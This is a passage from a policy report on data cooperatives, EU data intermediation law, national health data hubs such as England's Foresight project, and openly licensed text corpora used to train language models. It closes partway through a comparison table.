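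None of this would trouble the people in the Salus Coop survey, who were not motivated by money. But it does mean that advocates should stop presenting data cooperatives as a source of income for ordinary people. Cooperatives still have fixed costs, and so far grants and founding companies have paid much of them.

### The EU's neutral intermediaries

The European Union tried to increase the supply of trustworthy intermediaries by regulating them. Its Data Governance Act, passed in 2022, has applied since September 2023. The act covers controlled reuse of protected data held by public bodies, services that connect people or companies with data users, and "data altruism", in which people and companies make data available for the general interest (Council of the EU, 2026, draft text).

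A company that wants to provide an intermediation service must notify a national authority but does not need a permit. Under Recital 38 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, the authority does not have to make an explicit decision, to avoid burdening small firms. Providers that meet the conditions can use a common EU label and logo.

The main condition is neutrality. According to the European Commission's register, an intermediary may charge for connecting the parties but may not sell the data or use it to develop its own product. It may use the data and metadata it acquires only to improve the intermediation service. The service must be a separate legal entity from the provider's other business, and its prices must not depend on whether a customer buys anything else from the group. According to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), the service can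 convert or store data, or remove identifying details, at a customer's request.

These rules put into law Delacroix and Lawrence's objection to companies acting as guardians of their own users' data. An intermediary under the Act can deliver de-identified records to an AI developer, but it can't train a model on them and sell it. That removes one conflict of interest but also the most profitable use of the data, so the intermediary has to depend on fees from customers who may not yet exist.

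Much of the market in AI training data falls outside the Act. Its definition of an intermediation service excludes companies that obtain data, add substantial value to it and license the result without putting holders and users in direct contact. It also excludes services that deal mainly in copyright material. A firm that buys rights from publishers and sells a cleaned-up corpus to AI developers therefore does not need to notify anyone under the Act.

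The Commission's register listed 33 intermediation services in May 2026, including 12 in France and 10 in the Netherlands. Belgium had three, Finland, Spain and Sweden had two each, and Austria and Hungary had one each. The other 19 member states had none. Slow administration explains some of the gap. The Dutch regulator has enforced the Act only since November 2024, more than a year after it began to apply, according to ACM's *Data Governance Act*, which announced the country's first registration.

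The Act regulates the services of data cooperatives as a kind of data intermediation, but neither JoinData nor Salus Coop was on the register, and MIDATA is outside the EU. Judging by their names, most of the listed services handle business data in a particular sector, such as property, law or space. One of the two Spanish services collects employment, tax and debt documents and checks them so that lenders can use them immediately, while the other links organisations for economic and health analysis. The register does not record whether data obtained through a listed service has been used to train an AI model, and neither Spanish service presents itself as a supplier of training data.

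Data altruism has attracted even fewer organisations. To be recognised, they must be non-profit, publish how they use data and money, and obtain consent that donors can revoke. On 31 March 2025, the European Commission's *Registre de l’UE des organisations altruistes en matière de données reconnues* listed only DATALOG, a Barcelona association that Universitat Pompeu Fabra helped to start. DATALOG lets people donate data about city life and gives researchers protected access to it. In July 2026 datos.gob.es called it one of the pioneers on the list, so others may have joined since. The Commission had planned a detailed rulebook for such organisations but dropped it, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*.

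### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move the remaining provisions into the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data from connected devices. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the amendments as technical and lists developing trustworthy AI as one reason to make data easier to use.

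Under the proposal, intermediaries would no longer have to notify an authority. They could register voluntarily, and only registered providers could use the EU label, according to Taylor Wessing. The proposal would also replace the requirement for a separate legal entity with a looser separation of functions, so one company could run an intermediation service alongside its other business. The European Commission lists the voluntary label among the ways small firms would save time and money.

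Critics objected to this for opposite reasons. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, argued that the rules on data intermediaries and data altruism had not worked and that lawmakers should delete them without replacement. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was removing safeguards without finding out why so few organisations had signed up.

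EDRi's diagnosis is more convincing. If the Act's duties had scared off providers, intermediaries should have done better in Britain, which never adopted it. But the UK government found similar problems when it asked for evidence. Few people knew what intermediaries were, and organisations holding personal data lacked the confidence to pass it to one. Some small firms probably spent time and money complying with the European rules, so relaxing them may add a few intermediaries to the register, but it would not bring them customers. The Frankfurt School's position is also reasonable if one thinks that a label nobody looks for is not worth administering.

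The proposal is not yet law. In June 2026 two European Parliament committees produced a joint draft with its own rules on intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Member state governments agreed their position on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they were heading into negotiations with Parliament. The 2022 Act continues to apply until the two sides agree and the new law takes effect.

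### Lenders in India, advertisers in Japan

India's account aggregators show what an intermediary can do when both sides want the data shared. The Reserve Bank of India created a licence for them in 2016, and large banks began using them in 2021. When a shopkeeper applies for a loan, the lender asks an aggregator for her bank statements, and the aggregator shows her a request that states which data the lender wants, why and for how long. If she agrees, her bank encrypts the statements and sends them to the lender through the aggregator, which cannot read or keep them and may not run any other business.

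By the Indian government's count, more than 100 million people had linked accounts to the system by 2025. A shopkeeper applying for a loan gets a decision, and the lender gets reliable statements without handling paper or risking forgery. Neither has to care about a common pool of data, so getting people to participate is hardly a problem. The Reserve Bank also dealt with reluctant suppliers by requiring regulated firms that draw data from the system to supply data to it. None of the British data trust pilots had such power over the companies whose data they needed.

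Aggregators are acceptable because they store nothing, but this also means they never build up a dataset to train AI on. A lender may well run an applicant's statements through a machine-learned credit model, and it may later train its own models on the loans it has made, within the limits of the applicant's consent and the law. In that case the lender would be a source of AI data, and the aggregator would only have delivered the statements.

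Japan went further in letting an intermediary decide for people. Under 2018 government guidelines, a person can entrust data to an "information bank", which chooses the companies that receive it, within limits the person has set. In return, the person may get discounts, points or a more tailored service. The IT Federation of Japan, an industry body, certifies the banks, but certification is voluntary. The federation awarded the first certificates in 2019, including one to Sumitomo Mitsui Trust Bank. Only a handful of companies followed, some with certificates for services they had not yet opened, and none of the services attracted large numbers of users.

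An information bank would suit an AI developer better than an Indian aggregator would, because it could release many people's records without asking each person again. But the companies expected to use information banks wanted to target offers at individual customers, and their loyalty cards and apps probably already gave them most of the data they needed.

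## How have national health data hubs been governed, and what did AI developers get from them?

England, France and Finland have all run national health data hubs for years. Unlike cooperatives, these hubs do not have to recruit members, and their difficulties have been over who may use the records and for what. England has had this dispute three times, over a programme called care.data in 2014, a second plan to collect family doctors' records in 2021, and Foresight in 2025, an AI model that researchers had trained on data gathered for work on Covid-19. Foresight's developers lost access before they had taken out any results. Others can examine the published results of Delphi-2M, a smaller model trained on volunteers' data.

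### Why care.data and the 2021 plan failed

Each general practice (GP surgery) in England controls its own patients' records. The partners who own the practice decide what to share and are legally responsible for it, according to *Data sovereignty and stewardship* by Ali (2026), a trainee GP in London. Researchers want these records because they cover almost everyone and include illnesses and prescriptions that never lead to a hospital visit. The National Health Service (NHS) has held hospital records centrally for decades, and it has twice tried and failed to do the same with GP records.

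The first attempt was care.data, which NHS England, the body that runs the health service, announced in 2013. A government agency was to extract coded GP records every month, link them to hospital records and supply versions of the linked data to researchers, planners and companies. Patients were included unless they told their GP they objected. In January 2014 the NHS posted a leaflet to households across England. It did not mention care.data and had no opt-out form, and fewer than a third of adults in a BBC poll the next month remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that the agency's predecessor had supplied 13 years of hospital data to a society of insurance actuaries. NHS England postponed the collection, planned trials in a few areas, and never extracted the data. Ministers closed the programme in July 2016.

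By then more than a million people had objected to the agency passing on their records. The agency had admitted in 2015 that it had not acted on about 700,000 of these objections, because applying them as worded would also have stopped things like invitations to cancer screening. Objections also covered less than people assumed, because the agency treated hospital data as anonymous, and so not subject to opt-outs, once it had removed the identifying details. The ICO, the data protection regulator, examined the process and found that it followed the regulator's code, according to HSJ, a magazine for health managers. Campaigners said the NHS was ignoring patients' choices, and they and the ICO were probably both right.

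The second attempt followed much the same course in less time. In May 2021 the agency, by now called NHS Digital, announced that it would start collecting GP records on 1 July. Patients who wanted theirs left out had to return a form to their surgery by 23 June. More than a million people registered an opt-out in June alone, and the national total rose to about three million, or roughly one patient in twenty. Some practices in east London said they would withhold their records. The government moved the start to September and then dropped the date. It promised to resume only when it could delete the data of patients who opted out after their records were collected, clear the backlog of opt-outs, keep the records in a secure environment and run a proper information campaign.

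Both plans would have copied all the data to a central store before deciding how it would be used. As a result, patients objected to an open-ended list of users, including companies, and GPs were legally responsible for a transfer they could not explain to their patients.

### OpenSAFELY

A team at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY in 2020 with epidemiologists in London and the suppliers of GP software. It leaves patient records in the data centres where those suppliers already keep them. Researchers never browse the records. They write analysis code against dummy data, which has the same columns but invented contents. The platform then runs the code on the real records, and staff check the resulting tables before releasing them. OpenSAFELY publishes each project's code and a log of every run, so anyone can look up what code a project ran and when.

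The platform produced its first results in May 2020, about six weeks after the first lockdown began. The published study covered 17 million adults and nearly 11,000 deaths from Covid-19. It found that Black and South Asian people were more likely to die from the disease than white people of the same age and sex, and that other illnesses and poverty explained only part of the difference. The platform has since won enough trust to expand. In 2025 NHS England approved its use for research beyond Covid and wrote to practices about the change, according to *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* in Pulse, a magazine for GPs.

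OpenSAFELY is less useful to AI developers than to researchers doing counts and regressions, who can specify the whole analysis in advance. Training a large model usually means inspecting the examples that made a run go wrong and trying again. It also usually requires graphics processors, which a GP software supplier has little reason to install. Developers also want to take the trained model away, but the people who check OpenSAFELY's outputs expect tables.

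### The Health Data Research Service

In April 2025 the British government announced a Health Data Research Service with up to £600 million in funding, including up to £100 million from Wellcome, a medical research charity. It was to give researchers one place to apply instead of the many bodies they deal with now. NHS England's *Lessons learned and recommendations*, an evaluation published in May 2026, describes the service as a new government-owned company that will take over NHS England's programme for supplying research data. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records and is hostile to most of the institutions discussed here, points out in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the money lasts only five years.

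The service inherits a network of national and regional secure data environments. People interviewed for the evaluation of these environments named information governance, meaning the approvals needed before anyone can use data, as a significant barrier to growth. Funding had stopped and started. Regions had built different systems with different rules, and GP, community and mental health data were scarce. NHS England had expected large benefits within three years but now thinks they will take ten. The programme's clearest achievement was helping to sign up 1.6 million people for trials and other studies, which has little to do with AI training data.

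Control over access remains split. The company is meant to run the service, while national and regional NHS bodies hold most of the hospital data and GP practices control their own records. The evaluation recommended defining a single "front door", clarifying how the new service's role differs from those of other national bodies, and considering a law to speed up approvals. Ali describes a proposed shift in control over patient records "from clinicians to politicians". If Parliament makes that change, practices would lose the power to refuse, which helped to stop two earlier plans to collect GP data, and the service could get that data.

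### Applying for data in France and Finland

France created its Health Data Hub by law in 2019, largely to provide access to the national health database, which holds insurance claims and hospital stays for nearly the whole population. An applicant sends the hub a protocol. A committee of scientists, ethicists and patients' representatives then advises on whether the study is sound and in the public interest, normally within a month. After that, the data protection regulator, the CNIL, has two months to authorise the project and can take two more. Projects that fit one of the CNIL's standard methods do not need individual authorisation.

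Officially, this takes three to five months. Applicants have often waited much longer, because someone still has to extract the data after approval and because a dispute over the hub's American cloud host delayed the transfer of the full database to the hub's own platform.

The hub's first call for projects, in 2019, drew 189 applications, from which it chose ten, including several AI projects. In one of these, Hydro, the French company Implicity aimed to predict heart failure by linking readings from patients' pacemakers to their hospital records. The American regulator has since cleared a heart failure algorithm from Implicity. The clearance does not show how much the hub contributed to the algorithm, but the hub seems well suited to companies that have their own data and need only patient outcomes.

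Finland's Findata began work in 2020 under a 2019 law. A researcher who needs records from several public bodies sends Findata one application instead of applying to each one. Findata has three months to decide once the application is complete, and can extend this by three more. It then has 60 working days to collect the records, link them, replace the identity numbers with codes and put the result in a secure environment. Applicants pay for the decision, the hours staff spend preparing the data and the use of the environment. Finnish researchers complained early on that studies of public registers had become slower and more expensive than under the old system, in which they could often analyse the records on their own university's computers.

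The Finnish law's limits on how data can be used matter more to AI companies than its fees. The law allows access to individual records for scientific research, but for "development and innovation" it generally allows only aggregate statistics, which cannot be used to train a patient-level model. A company that wants to train one therefore has to present its project as research, usually with a university or hospital, or get data elsewhere.

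### What the European Health Data Space will require

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require every member state to run a body like Findata. It covers both treatment and secondary use, meaning any use of health records beyond the patient's care. The secondary-use rules apply from 26 March 2029 for most data and from March 2031 for the rest, including genomic data.

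Under the European Health Data Space regulation, each EU country must set up at least one health data access body. Hospitals, insurers, registries and makers of health apps will have to supply the data they hold once that body approves a use. Applicants describe their purpose and the data they need, and the body has three months to decide, which it can extend by three more. The regulation explicitly permits using the data to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems, which removes the doubt that Finnish law created. It forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm the people concerned, such as raising their insurance premiums.

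Approved users will work in a secure environment, with anonymised data unless they show that they need records with coded identities. They may take out only results that contain no personal data, and must publish their findings within 18 months. The regulation leaves open whether a trained model counts as such a result, so the access bodies will have to decide, and may well decide differently.

Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to change their minds. Member states can pass laws that override the opt-out for certain public-interest purposes. The European Parliament and the national governments argued hard over the opt-out, since the Commission's original proposal did not include one.

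### Foresight

Foresight is the best test so far of whether a national hub can supply an AI developer at full scale. *CCU078*, the project's entry in the public register of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that coordinates health data research, dates its approval to 22 December 2023. The applicants were Richard Dobson and Chris Tomlinson, of King's College London and University College London. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. The developers' own counts differ, possibly because the team trained several versions. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, while *Foresight*, a slide presentation by Ellershaw (2025), gives 57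 million and about 8 billion.

The model learned as language models do, by predicting the next token in a sequence. The team turned each patient's coded history into such a sequence, using a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens plus others for the passing of time and the patient's age. To estimate someone's risk, the model generates many possible continuations of their history. If 12 in 100 include a stroke within a year, the estimated risk is 12%. According to Ellershaw's slides, an earlier version had learned from the data of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital.

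The hub supplied the computing power as well as the records, and computing power was a bottleneck. Ellershaw and colleagues describe setting up the first cluster with multiple graphics processors in NHS England's secure data environment, with help from Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks. NHS England states that neither company could see the data or the model. The cluster was small, with eight mid-range processors, and trained a model of 243 million parameters in four days. That model is far smaller than a commercial chatbot's, but its size is less of a handicap because its vocabulary is 40,000 medical codes.

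#### The legal purpose

In the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, the government directed NHS Digital to collect a set of GP records for work on Covid-19. Foresight combined these with hospital, vaccination and other records. Its lawful purpose was therefore research on Covid-19, and its title in the register was "a generative AI model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". The register lists 29 datasets the project could access, although the developers' slides mention only eight.

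Whether the project kept to that purpose depends on what counts as Covid-19 research. The developers planned to test the model on direct effects of the disease, such as death after infection, and on "indirect" effects. For the indirect effects, they would predict about 1,500 conditions in 2023. The pandemic disrupted so much health care that almost any illness that year might count as an indirect effect. Tomlinson told The Independent that the team was looking at Covid outcomes but also testing whether the model could generalise to hospital admissions, deaths and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. The register entry described the prospect of "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", with uses such as screening and simulated drug trials.

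That is a general medical model with an added Covid-19 evaluation. A lawyer could defend the wording, but a patient who had heard in 2020 that the GP data was for fighting the pandemic would not have expected such a model.

#### The objection and the pause

NHS England publicised the project in May 2025. On 29 May the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO and to stop processing the data in the meantime. The two bodies had not known that anyone was using the pandemic GP data to train an AI model. The RCGP (2025) said GPs wanted to be sure that nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope". Within days NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

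The GPs complained mainly about process. They were the legal controllers of the original records but learned about Foresight from the publicity. HDR UK had described the project in its own register, but medConfidential (2025) argued in a complaint to the ICO that NHS England's register contained only one line from 2020, three years before Foresight began. NHS England told Pulse that the project had strict governance and controls. This was true of the secure environment but did not answer the question about purpose.

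Opt-outs were another grievance. The GP data excluded people who had refused to share their records, but ZME Science reported that the refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries, and that nobody could remove a person's record from the trained model. However, a full training run took four days, so the team could have retrained the model every year without the data of people who had since objected.

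#### What the preprint shows

The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, they say that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had run initial evaluations of its predictions. They had not yet asked NHS England to check and release the figures, so the preprint reports no measured accuracy. Nobody outside the project knows whether Foresight beats the baseline its developers chose, a logistic regression on counts of each patient's past codes.

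medConfidential asks what basis there then was for the enthusiastic claims of 2025. It has a point. NHS England's case study still states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and no checked result supports that. The absence of results does not show that the model failed, either, since the pause came before the team had exported anything.

The ICO's findings on Foresight are hard to establish. medConfidential reports that the ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the legal controller, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid-19 project. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests. medConfidential also reports that eight other projects using the same data went before NHS England's independent advisory group, that most had to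 improve their applications, and that Foresight never applied.

In 2026 a new government direction removed the rule that had caused problems for Foresight and allowed the pandemic GP data to be used for other purposes, according to medConfidential, which calls this the formal end of the "Covid only" promise. The project was still paused at the time of the preprint. Its developers had worked with the records of nearly everyone in England for about 17 months and came away with a method and a description of the data.

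### Delphi-2M

In 2025, a team from Germany, Britain and Denmark published Delphi-2M, which adapts the architecture behind GPT models to medical histories. They trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers, using each person's diagnoses in order of age, together with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The model estimates how likely each of more than 1,000 diseases is to come next, and how soon.

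The team tested Delphi-2M on volunteers kept out of training. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to someone who goes on to develop a disease than to someone who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over diseases, Delphi-2M scored about 0.76 for the near future and about 0.70 ten years ahead. This accuracy is useful for planning and roughly comparable with that of established risk scores for single diseases, but too imprecise to tell an individual what to expect.

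They then ran the model, without changing its parameters, on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, where it averaged about 0.67. Some of the gap may come from differences between the tests, and some from the change of country, since Danish doctors record illness in their own way. Foresight lacks this kind of evidence, a published result for an unchanged model on outside data. The Danish records stayed in Denmark because the model was sent there.

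Other teams have also used UK Biobank data. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) used 5.1 million dated diagnoses from 502,383 participants, trained a similar model on 70% of them, and then examined what the model had learned internally. Developers benefit when many teams can use the same data and check their results against each other's. The number of such papers is probably the best sign that UK Biobank supplies AI research in a way the national hubs do not yet. Its openness has also led to leaked copies of its data.

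UK Biobank's weakness is its unrepresentative sample. It recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69, who were healthier, better off and more often white than the British population. Its medical histories are also sparse. *TRAIL-UKB* has about ten diagnoses per person, compared with some 175 events per person in Foresight, although Foresight also counts repeat visits and prescriptions. When King's College London announced Foresight, it emphasised coverage and said that only the NHS environment made access to 57 million people possible.

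Scale alone no longer sets public hubs apart. *TWICE* (2026), which forecasts the course of patients in intensive care, discusses Delphi-2M alongside a model trained on data from 118 million patients in the commercial pool of Epic, an American supplier of hospital software. Unlike a software company, a national hub can offer data on a whole population, including people who rarely see a doctor.

### Consent, opt-out and statutory permission

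These projects relied on different forms of authority. Consent requires each person to agree before their data is included, while under statutory permission a law lets a public body approve uses whether or not the people concerned agree. An opt-out is an exception to statutory permission, and its value depends on which data it covers and whether people hear of it in time.

| Basis | Example | Who is in the data | What a person can do | Main weakness for AI training |
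|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | UK Biobank, on which Delphi-2M trained | Half a million volunteers | Decline at the start, withdraw later | Volunteers differ from the population |
| Permission with an opt-out | England's national data, on which Foresight trained | About 57 million people | Object, with effect on some datasets only | People may not hear of a new use |
| Permission with little or no opt-out | Danish registers, on which the team tested Delphi-2M | Nearly everyone | Rely on the law and the regulator | Depends wholly on trust in the state |

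Consent is the strongest moral basis for using health data, but it is less specific than it sounds. UK Biobank's volunteers signed up between 2006 and 2010 for health research in general, years before anyone proposed training a generative model on their diagnoses. Most would probably not mind, but they agreed to a broad purpose and trusted an institution, which is similar to what the Danish law assumes.

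For training, a person's original decision about sharing their data matters more than a later withdrawal, because withdrawing stops future copies of the data but a finished model keeps what it learned from the record until someone retrains it. An opt-out therefore protects people only if they know about a project before the training run. Under the English system, patients could not have known about Foresight unless they read HDR UK's register.

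Opt-outs also affect the quality of the data. Losing a random 5% of people would barely affect a model, but if the 5% who objected in 2021 belong disproportionately to communities with reason to distrust the state, the model will be worse for those communities and the data will be less representative of the population. No form of permission solves this if the people concerned lose confidence. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, a British focus group study, found that participants' trust depended on patient benefit, suitable custodians and strict control of access.

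Statutory permission with a clear, limited and enforceable opt-out seems the best of these options for models meant to serve a whole population. The EU has taken this approach. It needs public notice of each AI project before training begins and an opt-out that covers every dataset, both of which England lacked in 2025.

### Speed and coverage against the purpose people were told of

The pandemic provides the strongest case for hubs. Researchers using OpenSAFELY told doctors within weeks who was most at risk, and no consent-based study could have recruited 17 million adults in that time. Broad coverage matters just as much for rare conditions. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 570 patients among 57 million people but perhaps five in UK Biobank, which is too few for a model to learn from. People who never volunteer for studies also get worse predictions from models trained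 only on those who do. The harm from restricting AI training to consenting volunteers would fall mostly on people who are already badly served.

However, critics of projects from care.data to Foresight have complained that the NHS collects data for one purpose and then uses it for others. The complaint holds even if no record leaks and the new purpose is a good one. People gave up an ordinary protection in 2020 because of the emergency, and GPs shared records on that understanding. If the promise lasts only until the data becomes useful for something else, GPs have good reason to hesitate in the next emergency, when speed matters most.

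Defenders of wider use reply that heart disease and dementia also kill many people, and that it is perverse to withhold data that could help. medConfidential quotes Cathie Sudlow, who led a government-commissioned review of health data and co-authored the Foresight preprint, making this argument to a parliamentary committee. It is a good argument for changing the rule openly, as the 2026 direction did, but a much weaker one for stretching the old rule while it still applied.

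In practice, honesty about purpose conflicted less with speed than this suggests. The other eight projects asked the advisory group, rewrote their applications and got a decision. Foresight's team did not, and more than a year later it still could not publish an accuracy figure. Mistrust also continues to reduce the data available. The health minister James Frith told MPs that suspicion of Palantir, the American company behind the NHS's new data platform, was leading patients to opt out of data sharing, with about 60,000 more doing so in four months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. That is far below the rate of June 2021, but the datasets covered by the opt-out no longer include those patients.

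## Have shared pools of text, images and speech supplied general-purpose AI models?

Shared pools have so far supplied only small general-purpose models. Non-profits and small companies have assembled enough freely usable text to train a language model about as good as the commercial models of 2023, but not enough for a large modern one. The biggest developers mostly scrape the web, and when they pay, they usually deal directly with a publisher or platform. Several bodies have announced collective licences, under which one organisation sells permission on behalf of many owners. The best-documented payout under such a licence is in Norway, where the state was the customer.

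### A public trust for training data

The British pilots of 2019 asked organisations to give up some control over data they could have kept to themselves. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) instead starts from the publicly available articles, forum posts, pictures and code that developers were already taking. It proposes a national public trust that would scrape the internet, add data from big platforms and from the workers who rate AI answers, and license the result to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would go into funds for the people whose work keeps the commons alive. The paper's model for this is Canada's levy on cassettes and CDs, which pays Canadian artists.

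However, developers can scrape the same pages for free. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible because archives and researchers scrape too. They suggest a law requiring commercial models trained on scraped text to have the trust's authorisation. Without such a law, the trust could award a certificate like the Fair Trade label and offer lawful access, which scrapers lack, to text that is not openly licensed.

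The trust would also need to know that a licensed developer had used only its data. Before handing over a dataset, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and replies in it. A model that gave the planted replies to those inputs must have trained on that dataset. To show that it had trained on nothing else, the developer would hand over copies of the model saved at intervals during training, with a record of the data used between them. The trust would rerun some of that training and check that it produced nearly the same weights. Finally, the cloud company running the finished model would check that its digital fingerprint matched that of the model the trust had verified.

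Chan and colleagues acknowledged gaps in each step. They did not know whether any method of planting replies was both hard to detect and harmless to the model. There was no formal guarantee that the repeated training steps would expose cheating, and the fingerprint check fails if a developer runs the model on its own machines and keeps the weights secret. They expected AI-written text to weaken the trust's bargaining position over time, so they wanted the trust set up early.

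Parts of the plan exist separately. Non-profits have collected text on a large scale, but they give it away. Norway's National Library has paid for protected newspapers, and since 2024 a non-profit called Fairly Trained has certified companies that train with permission. The compulsory element, on which the trust's leverage depends, has only been proposed. The closest proposal came from an Indian government committee, which in December 2025 recommended a mandatory licence for AI training, with royalties tied to developers' revenue and a central body to collect them.

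### Two large collections of open text

Common Corpus, a collection led by the Paris company Pleias, contains about two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2025). Most of it is in the public domain. It includes old books and newspapers, laws, company filings, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia, in many languages. France's culture ministry supported the work, and a French public supercomputer centre helped with storage and processing. The collection overlaps very little with ordinary web scrapes because much of it comes from scanned documents that crawlers skip.

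*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including patents, court judgments, research papers and StackExchange questions. The text is mostly English. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the collection, says in an announcement of the same title that it worked on the project for two years with universities and companies. The Mozilla Foundation and the investor Sutter Hill Ventures helped pay for the work.

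Neither collection has members or trustees, and nobody can be sure who has downloaded it and trained on it.

An open licence isn't quite consent to AI training, either. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who chose one may never have thought of language models, though most such licences cover uses not yet invented. In practice, people also repost other people's work under licences they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues therefore left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, and a set of YouTube transcripts, both of which Common Corpus uses. Even so, they state in the notes to their model *Comma v0.1-2T* that they do not guarantee all its training text was openly licensed.

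Curators also disagree about "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. Wikipedia uses one, and the Common Pile accepts text released under them. GPT-NL, a project of the Dutch research organisation TNO with the IT cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, excluded such text from its *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) because, if a trained model counts as an adaptation, its developer would have to release the model under the same licence. An American corpus, KL3M, also excluded share-alike text, and Kandpal and colleagues report that it ended up consisting almost entirely of government documents. GPT-NL also left out most of Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages on which many developers rely. EU law lets owners refuse text mining through any machine-readable signal, and Common Crawl may have missed some of those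 refusals.

### How good the resulting models are

To isolate the effect of the training text, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection, and compared them on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on Common Corpus and two other open collections on every test, though the tests were in English and Common Corpus contains less of it. FineWeb, a filtered scrape of the ordinary web, gave the best results on most tests, but the Common Pile did best on the two that resemble school and university exams.

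They then trained two larger models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The table compares the one trained on 2 trillion tokens with three models of the same size and training length whose developers used unlicensed text. The averages are calculated from the scores published with *Comma v0.1-2T*.

| Model | Training text | Average on nine general tests | Average on two coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
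| Comma v0.1-2T | Openly licensed | 60.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | Unlicensed | 62.1 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | Unlicensed | 62.2 | 43.5 |
| OLMo Twin 7B | Unlicensed | 58.0 | 22.9 |

Comma's overall lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from coding. Its worst general result was on HellaSwag, a test of predicting what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation, where it scored 64.4 against Llama 2's 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that training on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport helps models on this test. The Common Pile contains little of that material, probably because few people who write about their hobbies add a licence.

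Comma also had the advantage of being newer than Llama 2, which was nearly two years old when Comma came out in June 2025. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from the same spring, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues reasonably object that models with such different budgets can't be compared fairly. But more money would not have solved the problem, because the open text was already running out. The 2-trillion-token training run went through some sources as many as 16 times.

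Langlais and colleagues trained two much smaller models on Common Corpus and found them comparable to others of their size. This holds on a test of grammar in many languages, where their model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 0.797 and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 0.799. On two tests of everyday reasoning, their model scored 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored 0.594 and 0.593. Neither did well, since each question had two possible answers and guessing would score about 0.5. Langlais and colleagues conclude that Common Corpus is only large enough for small models.

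Small models trained on clean text may still have a use. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a method for reducing the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text, and includes a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. That model did better than other open models of about its size but trailed Comma and the models trained on unlicensed text. Demand for Comma seems modest; its download page has shown 551 downloads in a month.

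### Books, voices and guardianship

Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, based at the law school library, began in 2024 with money from Microsoft and OpenAI. Its first large release, in June 2025, was a collection of almost a million public-domain books that Google had scanned from Harvard's shelves, about 242 billion tokens. Harvard released them under early-access terms rather than a standard open licence. Libraries hold a great deal of good text that the web lacks, but this collection is less than 1% the size of Qwen3 8B's training data. The AI developers' money helped pay for preparing the text, which nobody had to license.

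The Mozilla Data Collective, which the Mozilla Foundation launched in 2025, is closer to an intermediary. Organisations and communities put their datasets on its platform and set the terms for each. Its best-known dataset is Common Voice, which contains recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud in more than a hundred languages. Mozilla puts these recordings in the public domain. Meta used Common Voice and other sources to train a speech model covering 53 languages.

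Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted to keep control of its speech data. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading, and in ten days some 2,500 people gave it about 300 hours of speech. It built its own speech recogniser for Māori and turned down an American company's offer to buy the recordings. Te Hiku shares its data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It looks after the recordings for the community without claiming to own them, and grants access only for uses that benefit Māori.

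A licence like this covers only one collection of recordings, however. The paper released with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in 2022 listed almost 1,400 hours of Māori audio, several times what Te Hiku had gathered. OpenAI had taken its audio from the internet. Te Hiku objected publicly, but its licence did not cover recordings from other sources.

| Pool | Size | Terms | Who runs it | Models trained on it |
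|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Public domain and open licences | Pleias, with public support | Pleias 350M and 1.2B |
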